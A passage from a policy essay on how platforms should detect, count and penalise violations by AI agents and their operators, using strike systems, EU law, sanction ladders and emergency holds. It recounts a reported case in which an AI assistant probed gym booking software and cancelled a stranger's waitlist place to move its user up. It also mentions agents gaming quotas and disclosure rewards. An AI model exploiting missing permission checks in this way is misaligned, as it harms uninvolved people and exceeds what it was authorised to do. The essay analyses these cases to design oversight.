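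Few of these blocks are penalties. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents as a precaution, since it had reportedly seen no unauthorised or rogue ones. The other blocks can be judged by what a developer would have to do to regain access. Yelp wants payment, so its block is a way to charge for access. Bank of America's restriction looks like a security measure, provided that the bank lifts it once the rules on liability are ready.

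Amazon's block is partly a penalty for concealment, but labelling Muse would probably not have ended the dispute, because Amazon had asked Meta to leave Amazon's shop out of the product entirely. That is closer to a refusal to do business. Amazon may be entitled to refuse, though its lawsuit against Perplexity has not settled that question. Either way, the refusal is not evidence that Muse is dangerous.

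How much a company blocks is better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gives. Citi bars outside agents from logging in and making transactions, but still lets customers give some services read-only access to their account information. This removes most of the danger and keeps a useful function. If a shop refused even a labelled agent that asked its user to confirm every purchase, security would be a much less convincing explanation.

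A platform that competes with the agents it polices should hold its own agents to the same rules and publish what outside agents must do to gain access. It should also let an independent party review any block on a rival. If it turns agents away for commercial reasons, it should not record a violation against them, because other platforms might mistake the record for proof of misconduct. The AI AGENT Act would add some outside scrutiny by requiring large platforms to report refusals.

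### A separate track for developers

Unlike an app store, a platform on which agents act often has no developer account to suspend. It therefore needs separate steps for developers, which should leave the operators' records alone:

| Step | When the platform takes it | What the developer has to do | What well-behaved operators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault notice | Unrelated operators' agents break the same rule | Confirm the fault or dispute it | Nothing |
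| Deadline for a fix | The developer confirms the fault, or the evidence is strong | Submit a plan and correct the fault | Nothing |
| Limit on the affected function | The deadline passes, or the harm is too serious to wait | Show that the correction works | One function |
| Suspension of the product | The limit does not contain the harm, or the developer refuses to cooperate over a serious fault | Pass the same test across all affected functions | All access through that product |

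The notice should identify the rule, the function and the version of the product, and include enough of the platform's log for the developer to reproduce the fault. It should also state how many unrelated operators the fault affects, since a developer will find it hard to dismiss the same failure at 40 of them.

Deadlines should depend on the work involved. A developer could add a missing label in a few days but might need two months to retrain a model. If waiting that long would be dangerous, the platform can limit the function at once and leave the deadline unchanged. The limit is then a way to contain the danger, and it implies no blame until the deadline has passed.

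Limits also put pressure on a developer that has nothing else to lose on the platform. If agents on one model can't cancel bookings and agents on a competing model can, some operators will switch, so the developer has a reason to correct even a fault that doesn't directly harm it. The pressure is weaker if operators have no good alternative, which is also when suspending the product would hurt them most.

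Before lifting a limit, the platform should test the corrected product. If the old version tried to cancel a stranger's booking in 4% of test runs, the platform would need 74 clean runs in a row to be sure that an unchanged version had less than a 5% chance of passing. The platform should then restore the function to deployed agents gradually, because the developer may have tuned the product to pass the test.

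A suspension should cover only the faulty product, not everything the developer makes. Google suspends related accounts, which makes sense against fraudsters who open spare accounts, but a fault in a company's shopping agent is no reason to exclude its translation tool. Unless the danger is immediate, operators should also get some notice before a suspension so that they can move to another product.

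Open-weight models need a different procedure, because the developer can publish a corrected version but each operator has to install it. The platform should send the fault notice to the developer and the operators, and give operators their own deadline for switching to the corrected version. Until then, it can limit the function for every agent that declares the faulty version and watch for others that behave the same way.

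### When a public regulator takes over

A platform can keep a product off its own service but can't correct it anywhere else. It should alert a public authority when a fault endangers people on other services, or when a developer ignores a serious fault after the deadline. It should report possible crimes, such as sexual images of children, immediately, whatever stage the developer has reached. A regulator is also the better judge when the platform competes with the developer and the two disagree about whether the product is safe.

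Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act lets the Commission open a structured dialogue with the developer before requiring any of these measures, so regulators can start with a mild step here too.

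Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine the developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, probably far more than it would lose if one platform suspended its product.

These powers will not help with most of the violations platforms handle. The Act's rules for general-purpose models mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, very large-scale risks. An agent that posts spam or jumps a waitlist may break none of them. The Act also gives companies that build AI systems on a model a formal right to complain about its developer, but a platform that only admits agents is usually not such a company. The platform can still send the Commission its evidence, but it should keep its own limits in place in the meantime.

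## Counting violations: what content-moderation strikes show

A fault notice to a developer does not go on the operators' records, but violations that an operator caused or could have prevented belong on that operator's record. The platform then has to decide how many violations warrant a penalty. Social networks do this with strikes, which are recorded violations that count towards the next penalty and usually expire. They designed these rules for people, who seldom post more than a few dozen times a day.

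### Strikes on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok

The table compares the rules that YouTube publishes with Facebook's, from Meta's *Restricting accounts* and Meta's *Counting strikes*, and with those in TikTok's *Content violations and bans*:

| | YouTube | Facebook | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Usually a warning | A strike, but only a warning follows | A warning strike |
| Later violations | First strike: no uploads for 1 week. Second: 2 weeks. Third: possible permanent removal | Strikes 2 to 6: limits on some features. Strike 7: no posting for 1 day. Strike 8: 3 days. Strike 9: 7 days. Strike 10 onwards: 30 days, and eventually a disabled account | A strike each time, and a permanent ban at an unpublished threshold |
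| Expiry of strikes | 90 days | 1 year | 90 days |
| Training | A course lets the warning expire after 90 days | An exercise removes a first strike, once in 12 months | None listed |
| Immediate removal | One case of severe abuse | One very severe violation, such as child sexual exploitation | One severe violation, such as threatening violence |

Facebook's strikes last about four times as long as YouTube's, so Facebook is less lenient compared with YouTube than it looks. Someone who breaks Facebook's rules ten times a year, at regular intervals, averages about 2.5 violations every 90 days, not far below YouTube's limit of three strikes.

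TikTok counts strikes separately for each policy and each feature, such as comments or live video, because almost 90% of repeat violators kept misusing the same feature and over 75% kept breaking the same kind of rule (de Bailliencourt, 2023, *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system*). It also sets stricter thresholds for more harmful violations and bans accounts that collect many strikes across all policies. These ideas are also useful for penalizing AI agents.

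Even Meta's published rules have been unclear. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the first decision on a permanent ban by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. The board found that one Meta page set the first 30-day restriction at five strikes and another set it at ten. It also found that strikes on Instagram never lead to a temporary suspension. Meta had restricted the banned user ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. He kept breaking the rules in ordinary posts, including two that threatened a journalist. The case is weak evidence against strikes in general, because the restrictions did little to limit the activity that broke the rules.

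### Meta's 2023 reform

Before February 2023, Facebook was quick to impose 30-day blocks on posting. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), who ran content policy at Meta, gives the company's reasons for moving most blocks to the seventh strike and putting more effort into explaining removals. The Oversight Board had repeatedly pressed Meta for more proportionate penalties. Meta also admitted that its moderators made mistakes. For example, a user who joked about being "on my way to kidnap" a tired friend for dinner could receive a strike for threatening violence.

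Bickert adds that long blocks had made trends in violations harder to spot and sometimes let bad actors stay on Facebook longer, presumably because a blocked user produces little new evidence. This is a weaker reason to be patient with agents, because an agent that acts 50,000 times a day produces as much evidence in one day as someone who posts five times a day produces in about 27 years.

The lesson that removes a first strike also came out of the board's work. In 2022 the board recommended that people who had shared private information should have a chance to edit it out. Meta went further and offered a short lesson for first violations of several policies. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over 7.1 million Facebook users opened the notice in about three months and 2.1 million, or 30%, completed the lesson. Nearly half of those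 who answered a survey chose "I didn't know the rule", and over 35% thought Meta had misunderstood their post. These answers support leniency towards first offenders, although people have a reason to plead ignorance. Meta does not say how many broke a rule again after the lesson.

A lesson for the operator would not be enough on a platform for agents, because it does not change the agent's settings. As the nearest equivalent, the platform could cancel a first strike once the operator has described what went wrong, fixed it and shown in tests that the fix works.

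### Whether people stop after a strike

The companies' own figures are encouraging. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, from 2019, states that 94% of people who receive a first strike never get a second. *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, published after YouTube introduced warnings, reports that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. Bickert reports that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes do not break the rules again within 60 days. PPC Land's *How content violations and penalties work in TikTok* reports that, around 2020, over 60% of TikTok users who received a first warning did not break the rules again. The groups and periods differ, so the percentages do not show which company's system works best.

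They also do not show that the strikes worked, because many people would have stopped anyway. Suppose someone breaks a rule by accident once every 270 days on average, at random, and pays no attention to warnings. The chance that this person goes 60 days without another violation is

e^(−60/270) = 0.80

or 80%, the same as Facebook's figure. A low repeat rate may also include people who left the platform, opened a second account or broke rules without anyone noticing.

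*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block, usually for conduct such as personal attacks or repeatedly reversing other people's edits. Within six months, moderators had blocked 38.5% of them again, and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. Longer blocks drove more people away but did not reduce repeat offences. Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who thought the block unfair were more likely to. Very active editors also reoffended more, perhaps partly because they had more opportunities.

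Repeat offences were much rarer among editors whose block a moderator had shortened. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that shortening the block made the system seem fairer. Moderators may also have shortened the blocks of editors they already expected to behave, which would produce the same result.

Better evidence that removals can work comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted those above a higher threshold and warned the commenters. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments just above and just below a threshold. These comments are almost alike, so a difference in what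 the commenters did next is probably due to the moderation.

People whose comments Facebook deleted broke fewer rules over the following weeks. They posted less at first, but their posting gradually recovered while violations stayed lower, so people leaving cannot easily explain the drop. Hiding comments had no significant effect. One of the three researchers worked for Meta. The method applies only to comments near the thresholds for hiding or deletion, which are unlikely to include the worst ones.

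Two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, support the result on hiding. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users, half of whom had offensive content filtered out of what they saw. The first filter reduced views of offensive comments by 12%, and the second reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither changed how much offensive content users posted, although the trials were large enough to detect very small effects.

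Deleting and hiding may have had different effects because Facebook told people about deletions. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of such research, suggests that removal may work only if the platform explains it and tells people about appeals and future consequences. It also reports that longer explanations worked better, and that explanations worked equally well from a human moderator or a bot. Similarly, quietly limiting an agent can protect other users, but an operator who doesn't know about the limit has no reason to correct anything.

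Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and found that users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator. Reddit's communities did not assign bots and humans at random, so the kinds of cases each handled may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also divided each user's later violations by their number of posts, which strike systems usually don't do, because three violations in six posts are very different from three in 300.

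### What EU law requires platforms to weigh

European law already takes the distinction into account. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to suspend anyone who frequently provides "manifestly illegal content", meaning content that a layperson can recognise as illegal without any analysis. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), the platform has to give a warning first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. Before suspending anyone, the platform has to consider at least four things:

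- the number of violations in a given period
- their proportion of everything the person posted in that period
- how serious they were and what consequences they had
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it

A platform has to publish its policy, with examples of what it takes into account, and report how many suspensions it imposes. It can set stricter rules for content related to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material. The same article requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit unfounded ones. This could apply to an operator whose agents file false reports. One way to identify such an operator is to use reliability scores that fall with each false report.

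Article 23 applies to people and companies, so the operator would face suspension, not the agent. Most of what agents do wrong on platforms, such as evading a booking limit, isn't manifestly illegal content, so the article rarely decides these cases. Its list of factors is still a good starting point, but it gives no formula for weighing them, and the first two can conflict.

### Why a fixed count misjudges agents

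Suppose a person posts five times a day and breaks a rule once in every 500 posts, while an agent acts 50,000 times a day and breaks a rule once in every 100,000 actions.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in 90 days | 5 × 90 = 450 | 50,000 × 90 = 4,500,000 |
| Violations in 90 days | 450 / 500 = 0.9 | 4,500,000 / 100,000 = 45 |
| Average time to three violations | 300 days | 6 days |

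The agent makes 1/200 as many mistakes per action as the person, but it reaches three strikes in six days, while the person has only about a 6% chance of three or more violations in any 90 days. YouTube's warning and temporary freezes would delay the agent's third strike, and so its removal, only until about day 29 if it resumed at the same pace after each freeze. By then it would have made four mistakes in 400,000 actions.

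However, the agent causes 50 times as many violations as the person. Someone who loses a booking because of the agent is not helped by the 99,999 other requests it handled correctly. A platform that considered only the violation rate would let an operator cause any amount of harm, as long as its agents handled enough requests to keep the rate low.

The fairer comparison depends partly on what the agent replaces. It would take 10,000 people like the one in the example to do the agent's work, and together they would commit 100 violations a day, while the agent commits one every two days. The platform is much safer with the agent if those people would otherwise have done the work, but if nobody would have done it, all 45 violations are additional harm.

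### A rule for rate, severity and total harm

A platform can test separately whether an operator is careless and whether the total harm is too great. The first test needs a violation rate, but a simple rate is too harsh on newcomers, since one mistake in an agent's first ten actions gives it an error rate of 10%. The platform can instead allow every operator a small fixed number of violations, plus more as its agents take more actions. It also needs to weight violations by severity. A duplicate post might count as 1, a misleading review as 5 and cancelling a stranger's booking as 20.

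With illustrative numbers, the platform would move an operator up a rung if, over 90 days,

weighted violations > 3 + (number of actions / 50,000)

and would limit what the agents can do, whether or not the operator was careless, if

weighted violations > 60

The table applies both tests to five accounts. Every violation except the cancelled booking has a weight of 1, and the totals assume that nobody intervenes.

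| Account | Actions in 90 days | Weighted violations | Limit in the first test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 450 | 0.9 | 3.0 | Passes both tests |
| The careful agent | 4.5 million | 45 | 93 | Passes both tests |
| An equally active agent with ten times the error rate | 4.5 million | 450 | 93 | Fails the first test within a day |
| A careful agent that is ten times as active | 45 million | 450 | 903 | Exceeds the cap of 60 after 12 days |
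| A slow agent that cancels one stranger's booking | 9,000 | 20 | 3.2 | Fails the first test at once |

At the end of a 90-day period, bad luck would put the person or the careful agent over a limit only about 1% of the time.

The very active agent is the reason for having two tests. Its operator has been as careful as the slower agent's operator, so a penalty would be unfair. But other users still suffer five violations a day. The platform can limit the agent to about 66,000 actions a day, which would keep it just below the cap on average. The operator could regain the lost volume by reducing the agent's error rate.

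The cap accounts for the number of violations, the allowance for their proportion and the weights for their gravity, which are the first three of Article 23's factors. Intention has to be handled outside the formula, by giving no allowance for violations that the operator ordered. Otherwise, an operator that gains $100 from each minor violation could plan to commit 60 every 90 days and collect $6,000 without exceeding the cap. Because orders are hard to prove, the weights should also reflect what the operator gains from a violation, not only what the victim loses. The most serious violations should bypass the count, as they do on all three social networks.

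A violation caused by a fault in the model, or by a malfunction that the operator is repairing on time, should count only towards the cap. It should still count there because the harm is just as real, even though the operator has not been careless.

Operators could try to pass the first test by adding harmless actions. If an agent sends 1,000 messages and 10 are spam, 1% of its messages break the rules. If the platform also counted 99,000 page views as actions, the rate would fall to 0.01%. The platform should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of action, such as the share of messages that are spam or the share of cancellations that are wrongful. Operators could still add pointless messages, but rate limits would make that harder.

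The cap applies only to violations the platform detects. If it detects 30% of them, 60 recorded violations mean about 200 real ones. To keep the real total to 60, the platform would have to set the cap at 18. Few platforms know their detection rate, but they can estimate it by having people check a random sample of actions.

A more basic objection is that hardly anyone can work out a weighted allowance in their head, whereas three strikes are easy to remember. The platform can keep a simple count for human accounts and show operators of agents their current totals and limits on a status page. Operators already run software that could read this page and slow an agent down before it reaches a limit. Another reasonable objection is that a large operator may commit more violations than a small one before facing a penalty. The cap limits this advantage, but a platform that removed the advantage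 entirely would in effect punish operators for being busy.

### Grouping violations with one cause

If a bug makes an agent send the same message 400 times in an hour, 400 strikes would be absurd. In similar cases, when Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user of each removal, it may count them as one strike. This makes sense because a strike is partly a warning, and nobody can respond to a warning they have not received.

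A platform for agents can count violations with the same cause as one incident until the operator has had time to act on the first notice, perhaps 24 hours. The incident counts as much as its most serious violation. Further violations with that cause after the deadline count as a new incident, because the operator has had a chance to stop them.

Grouping should affect only the first test. The 400 duplicates would add 1 to the measure of carelessness but 400 to the measure of harm. If the platform detected each message immediately, it would stop the agent after the 61st, and other users would not receive the remaining 339. The operator would still have a nearly clean record, so it would not lose its business over one bug.

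The operator will usually want to attribute every violation to one cause, so the platform should group violations only if they involve the same error, under the same settings, within a short period. It should never group violations that the operator ordered, even if they share a single cause, such as an instruction to send 400 scam messages, because the operator could have stopped at any point.

### Expiry by days and by actions

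In 90 days without a violation, the person makes 450 posts, while the agent performs 450 actions in 13 minutes. If strikes expired after 450 clean actions, the agent could clear its record before anyone had read the first complaint. If they instead expired after 90 days regardless of activity, an operator could switch an agent off for three months and bring it back unchanged with a clean record.

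A violation should therefore expire only after 90 days and enough clean actions. An agent that breaks a rule once in 50,000 actions, the rate the first test allows, has only a 5% chance of performing 150,000 actions without a violation, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the agent now does better. The careful agent performs that many actions in three days, so the 90 days matter more for such an agent.

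The same requirement would take the person 82 years. For less active accounts, the platform could instead require as many clean actions as the account performed in the 90 days before the violation, about 450 for the person. Someone who stops posting for a long time would keep an old strike, so all minor violations should expire after a year, as on Facebook. An operator could exploit this by leaving its agents idle for a year, but few businesses could afford to.

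The platform should drop actions from the calculation when it drops the violations from the same period. Otherwise it would compare a year of violations with 90 days of activity.

Platforms discover some violations late. Meta doesn't give strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, but for serious violations it goes back up to four years. The same 90-day limit suits agents, because by then the operator may have replaced the model or rewritten the instructions. The platform should still repair the harm, and it can make an exception for serious violations, as Meta does.

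### Counting across a fleet

A platform that counts each agent's violations separately lets an operator avoid penalties by using more agents. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, each of which takes 500 actions a day and commits two minor violations in 90 days. No agent reaches three strikes, but together they commit 200 violations in 4.5 million actions. If the platform counted the agents as one account, their violations would far exceed both the first limit of 93 and the cap of 60.

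The fixed allowance of 3 and the cap should therefore apply once to each operator. If every agent had its own allowance, an operator with 100 agents would be allowed 300 violations, plus any more earned through the agents' activity. Social networks already treat spreading violations across accounts as an offence. TikTok may ban a user for it, and YouTube may terminate all of a person's channels if they use another channel to get around a restriction.

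A fleet's total can also hide one bad agent. Suppose 99 of the 100 agents break a rule once in 100,000 actions and the other does so once in 1,000. The fleet would commit about 90 violations in 90 days, just within the first limit of 93, even though one agent caused half of them. The fleet would exceed the cap after about 60 days, which is a long time to leave such an agent running.

The platform should therefore also apply the first test to each agent separately. The bad agent would fail it in about six days, and the platform could then suspend that agent and leave the other 99 running. The operator would face the next penalty only if the whole fleet failed the test, or if the operator put the bad agent back to work without correcting it.

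## Setting the rungs and working a case through them

Once an operator has used up its allowance of violations, the platform must choose a measure. The Australian gym case is a good test of the options because the harm was small, several parties contributed to it, and the operator reported the flaw himself.

### The facts of the gym case

The incident happened in April 2026 and became public only in August. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, Andrew used WhatsApp to instruct his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The version is uncertain because OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, pointed out to ACS that nobody had specified the exact model.

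Andrew was fourth on the waitlist when he asked whether the assistant could move him up. Men's Fitness explains that the booking software checked for permission to make a reservation or join a waitlist, but apparently not to cancel. The assistant tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the waitlist, which moved Andrew up to third. That person would have had to rejoin at the back.

Almost all of this comes from Andrew. ASD's notice relies on ABC News' reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. The software company would not discuss the matter with ABC, Anthropic did not reply, and Andrew has deleted his blog post and declined to speak to the BBC. Men's Fitness reports that the assistant had booked weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months. The software company's log would show how far ahead it had booked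 and whether the cancellation happened.

Nobody has reported any action against Andrew or his assistant. Everything below about how the company could have handled the case is supposition and assumes his account is true.

### Eight rungs for operators and their agents

| Rung | What it prevents | Who bears the cost | Evidence needed | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice with a request to fix | Repetition by an operator that did not know of the fault | The operator, in time | One violation in the log | The deadline passes without a fix | The fix passes a test, which closes the case |
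| 2. Rate limit | Mass harm while the fault remains | The operator, and customers who wait longer | Several violations, or total harm above the cap | Violations continue within the limit | The agent stays clean as the limit rises |
| 3. Loss of particular permissions | One kind of violation | The operator, and users who need that function | A clear link between the violations and the function | The agent does the same harm another way | The fix passes a test of that function |
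| 4. Human approval for consequential actions | Serious actions that nobody intended | Whoever has to approve them, and customers who wait | A harmful action that no person approved | The approver lets violations through | The approver has had nothing to refuse for a long time |
| 5. Suspension of the agent | Everything that agent could do | The operator and the agent's customers | A serious violation, or the failure of narrower limits | The operator restarts the agent unchanged under another account | The fix passes a test, and the agent returns on rung 3 or 4 |
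| 6. Suspension of the fleet | The same conduct by the operator's other agents | The operator and all its customers | Violations across the fleet, or proof that the operator ordered or tolerated them | The operator refuses to correct its agents or orders more violations | Corrected agents return a few at a time |
| 7. Termination with loss of deposit | Any further activity by the operator | The operator, permanently, and its customers | Strong evidence of serious intent or repeated refusal, after the operator has had a chance to answer | There are signs of a crime | An appeal succeeds |
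| 8. Referral to authorities | Harm that the platform cannot stop by itself | The operator, which may face an investigation | Reasonable suspicion of a crime or of danger to others | The authority decides | The authority decides |

Each measure from the second rung to the seventh contains the agent and gives the operator a reason to correct it. The ladder still works, then, if the agent ignores penalties, as Anchor did in the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated.

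*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between restricting what an agent can do and excluding it from the system. It also proposes an intermediate measure, "soft exclusion", which keeps the agent running but confines it to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny. This could replace the rate limit for an agent that makes few but large transactions, such as a purchasing agent that places one $80,000 order a month, because slowing it down would achieve nothing.

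Requiring human approval ranks above removing one permission because it affects every consequential action the agent takes. An action is consequential if it spends more than a set amount, deletes something, affects another person or is hard to undo. If 1% of an agent's 50,000 daily actions are consequential, somebody has to review 500 a day, which takes more than eight hours at one minute each. A person with that many requests will probably stop reading them, so the platform should occasionally insert a test request that they should refuse. If an operator's whole business is changing bookings, though, approving each change would be much milder than losing permission to make changes, so the platform should reverse the two rungs.

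Referral is the top rung because its consequences may be the most serious, but a platform doesn't have to try the lower rungs first. It can report a suspected crime on the first day, while the agent is under a hold. It can also refer a case on weaker evidence than it would need for termination, since the authority will investigate before it punishes anyone.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* also proposes making measures more severe as the evidence becomes firmer, from closer scrutiny to restricted communication and then sanctions. This protects operators against harsh penalties based on weak evidence, but certainty alone should not raise a penalty. Even if a platform is certain that an agent posted the same advertisement twice, a notice is enough. The seriousness of the violation should determine the highest rung available, and the platform should use that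 rung only if the evidence is strong enough.

### The emergency hold

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone has assembled that evidence, so the platform needs an emergency hold. This is a freeze that the platform's software imposes within seconds, on little evidence, and that soon expires. A hold is not a rung, so it adds no strike, and the platform should not count it against the operator later.

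Thin evidence can be enough because a short freeze costs so little. Let p be the chance that the agent is doing harm, H the harm a hold would prevent per hour, and C what an hour's hold would cost a harmless operator. The hold is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is $2,000 and C is $50, the platform should impose a hold whenever p exceeds 50/2,050, or 2.4%. At that threshold, 40 of 41 holds would stop a harmless agent, so a hold proves nothing about the operator. Freezing only cancellations might cost a harmless operator $2 an hour, and the platform could then do so whenever p exceeds 0.1%.

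Few emergencies require a complete stop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six ways to intervene while an agent is running: pause it, modify what it is doing, narrow its permissions, ask a person, defer the action, or roll back to an earlier point. The design is for organisations that run their own agents. A platform cannot rewrite an outside agent's plan, but it can pause, narrow or defer the agent's requests, or send them to a person.

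A person should review each hold within perhaps an hour. The hold should end automatically after 24 hours unless the platform has confirmed from its log that the agent broke a rule. If the platform has confirmed a violation, it can replace the hold with a measure from the ladder and explain why. It may not know the cause of the violation by then, but it can keep a dangerous agent suspended while it waits for the operator's records.

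Competitors could abuse holds by sending false alarms. Johnson's rules for shared knowledge bases address this for dangerous content, such as leaked personal data. Any agent can send an urgent report, and a designated reviewer quickly decides whether it is credible. If it is, the system hides the content until a full review. A sender whose report proves unfounded loses more reputation than one whose ordinary complaint fails. This is a sensible deterrent for established accounts, but an operator with a supply of new accounts could ignore it. A newcomer's report alone should therefore not trigger a hold unless the platform's own log gives it some support.

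In the gym case, the first warning sign was a booking beyond the permitted period. Software that recognises such a booking can refuse it, but the attempt indicates that the agent is looking for ways around the rules and may find one the software does not recognise. A hold on automated requests from Andrew's account would have stopped the later cancellation, even though the company did not yet know about the flaw that allowed it. Andrew would have kept his valid bookings and could have logged in to make more himself.

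### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Customers and sellers may suffer if a platform freezes an agent halfway through a transaction. A traveller could end up with a flight but no hotel, or a seller could send goods and never be paid.

The platform should first revoke the agent's power to start anything new, then deal with what is already under way. The system in *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) interrupts the computations behind an agent in the same order. It cancels the old task's authority to produce output, then keeps that task's valid finished work for the task that replaces it.

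For each open transaction, the platform can finish it, reverse it or hand it to a person. The choice depends partly on whether anyone can undo what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing in the outside world. Reversible actions have an exact opposite, while compensable ones have no exact opposite but somebody can put things right at a cost. Nobody can acceptably undo an irreversible action. The table applies these classes to a travel agent that a platform suspends while it is arranging a customer's trip:

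| What the agent has done | Class | If the step is legitimate | If the step is part of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared prices | Changes nothing | Give the customer the results | Discard the results |
| Reserved a hotel room with free cancellation | Reversible | Hand the reservation to the customer | Cancel it |
| Paid for a flight with a $150 cancellation fee | Compensable | Issue the ticket | Cancel it and charge the fee to the party at fault |
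| Sent a guide a non-refundable deposit | Irreversible | Let it stand and give both sides a person to contact | Tell both sides and compensate whoever loses |

If a legitimate transaction needs only one more step, such as issuing a ticket the customer has paid for, the platform should complete that step itself and leave the agent suspended. If the transaction still requires a choice, the platform should hand it over to the customer, who may prefer to start again with somebody else.

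The platform should also avoid reversing more than it has to. Zhai and colleagues tested agents whose users changed their instructions halfway through a task. Undoing only the work from the first conflicting step onwards gave results about as good as starting again, and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The agents used simulated tools, and a user's change of mind is different from a violation, but a platform can apply the same principle and usually let the first nine bookings stand if the tenth broke a rule.

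Agents' own software will seldom help much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined, or 6%, offered any way to roll back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares newer recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services. The platform usually has to do this, as the booking company would in the gym case.

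*Always-On Agents* warns that a suspended agent may return and repeat a payment because its memory stops just before the first one, or reuse an approval meant for a single purchase. The platform can prevent repeat payments by numbering each transaction and refusing any repeated number. It can prevent reused approvals by cancelling all old ones before the agent restarts.

### When to skip rungs

Four circumstances justify starting above the first rung:

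- **Grave or irreversible harm.** The platform should suspend the agent at once, whoever was at fault, because a second violation would be too costly. Proof of the harm or of a serious attempt is enough for this.
- **Intent.** Asking an operator to fix something it ordered is pointless. The case can start with suspension of the fleet, since the operator could give the same order to another agent.
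- **Concealment.** An operator that disguises its agent or destroys records after a request to keep them should move up at least one extra rung, because the platform can no longer rely on what it reports.
- **Re-entry.** An operator that returns under a new identity should resume one rung above the one it had reached, provided that the platform has firm evidence of the link.

A platform can punish concealment fairly only if operators can find out what they have to disclose. Since March 2026, Amazon has required sellers' agents to identify themselves and to stop on request. One seller replied to Amazon's announcement, *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, that the link to the new policy led to the wrong page. Others asked whether the rule covered ordinary software for downloading orders or claiming reimbursements. An operator that fails to label its software amid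 such confusion deserves a notice, but one that removes a label to get past a block is concealing its agent.

When a sanctioned agent seeks re-entry after being modified, it may be unclear whether it is still the same agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the hypothetical example of a developer that changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and presents the result as a new model with a clean reputation. The paper calls how much must change before an agent counts as new a fundamental open question. A platform can largely avoid this question for an operator's record, because the strikes belong to the operator and remain however much it changes the agent. For that record, the changes matter only as evidence that the operator has fixed the fault.

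A case can skip rungs without going to the top. An operator that orders its agent to post one advertisement has acted intentionally, but termination would still be disproportionate.

### When to step down

Containment should end when the danger does, but a penalty can last longer. Once an operator has fixed a booking agent and the fix has passed a test, keeping the agent suspended protects nobody. The strike can stay on the record until the operator's agents have completed the required clean period. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes narrowing an agent's standing in proportion to its breach and restoring it after a remedy.

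An operator's promise that it has fixed the fault is not enough to justify restoring access. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber describes being suspended twice from Google's AI coding tools. The subscriber assumed that the first suspension was for using OpenClaw, which they had already removed by then. They acknowledged Google's policy in an appeal form and regained access in three days. By the subscriber's account, the real cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to reset a usage quota early, and it was still running. Google could probably have avoided the second suspension by naming the activity that triggered the first and checking that it had stopped.

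Prompt self-reporting should also lower the penalty, but a small discount may not persuade operators to report. Suppose the usual penalty is $1,000 and the platform detects 30% of incidents. An operator that keeps quiet expects to lose $300, so if it cared only about money, it wouldn't report an incident and pay $500 after a 50% discount. The platform could reduce the penalty for self-reported incidents to below $300. It could also keep the 50% discount and double the penalty for incidents that an operator knew about and hid. Hiding an incident would then cost $600 on average, compared with $500 for reporting it.

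*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends larger rewards for earlier disclosure, as in programmes that offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. This works well when each accomplice fears that another will confess first. A lone operator has no accomplice to fear, so the discount should depend on whether it reports before the platform or a victim notices. The paper also warns that agents might take turns breaking a rule and reporting it for the reward. Operators that report should therefore still have to repair the harm and give up their gains.

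### Deciding the gym case

The company can rule out some causes fairly easily. An ordinary malfunction is unlikely, because the cancellation moved Andrew up the queue just after he had asked to move up. Nobody has mentioned any planted text, so hijacking is also unlikely, and there is no evidence that Andrew ordered the removal.

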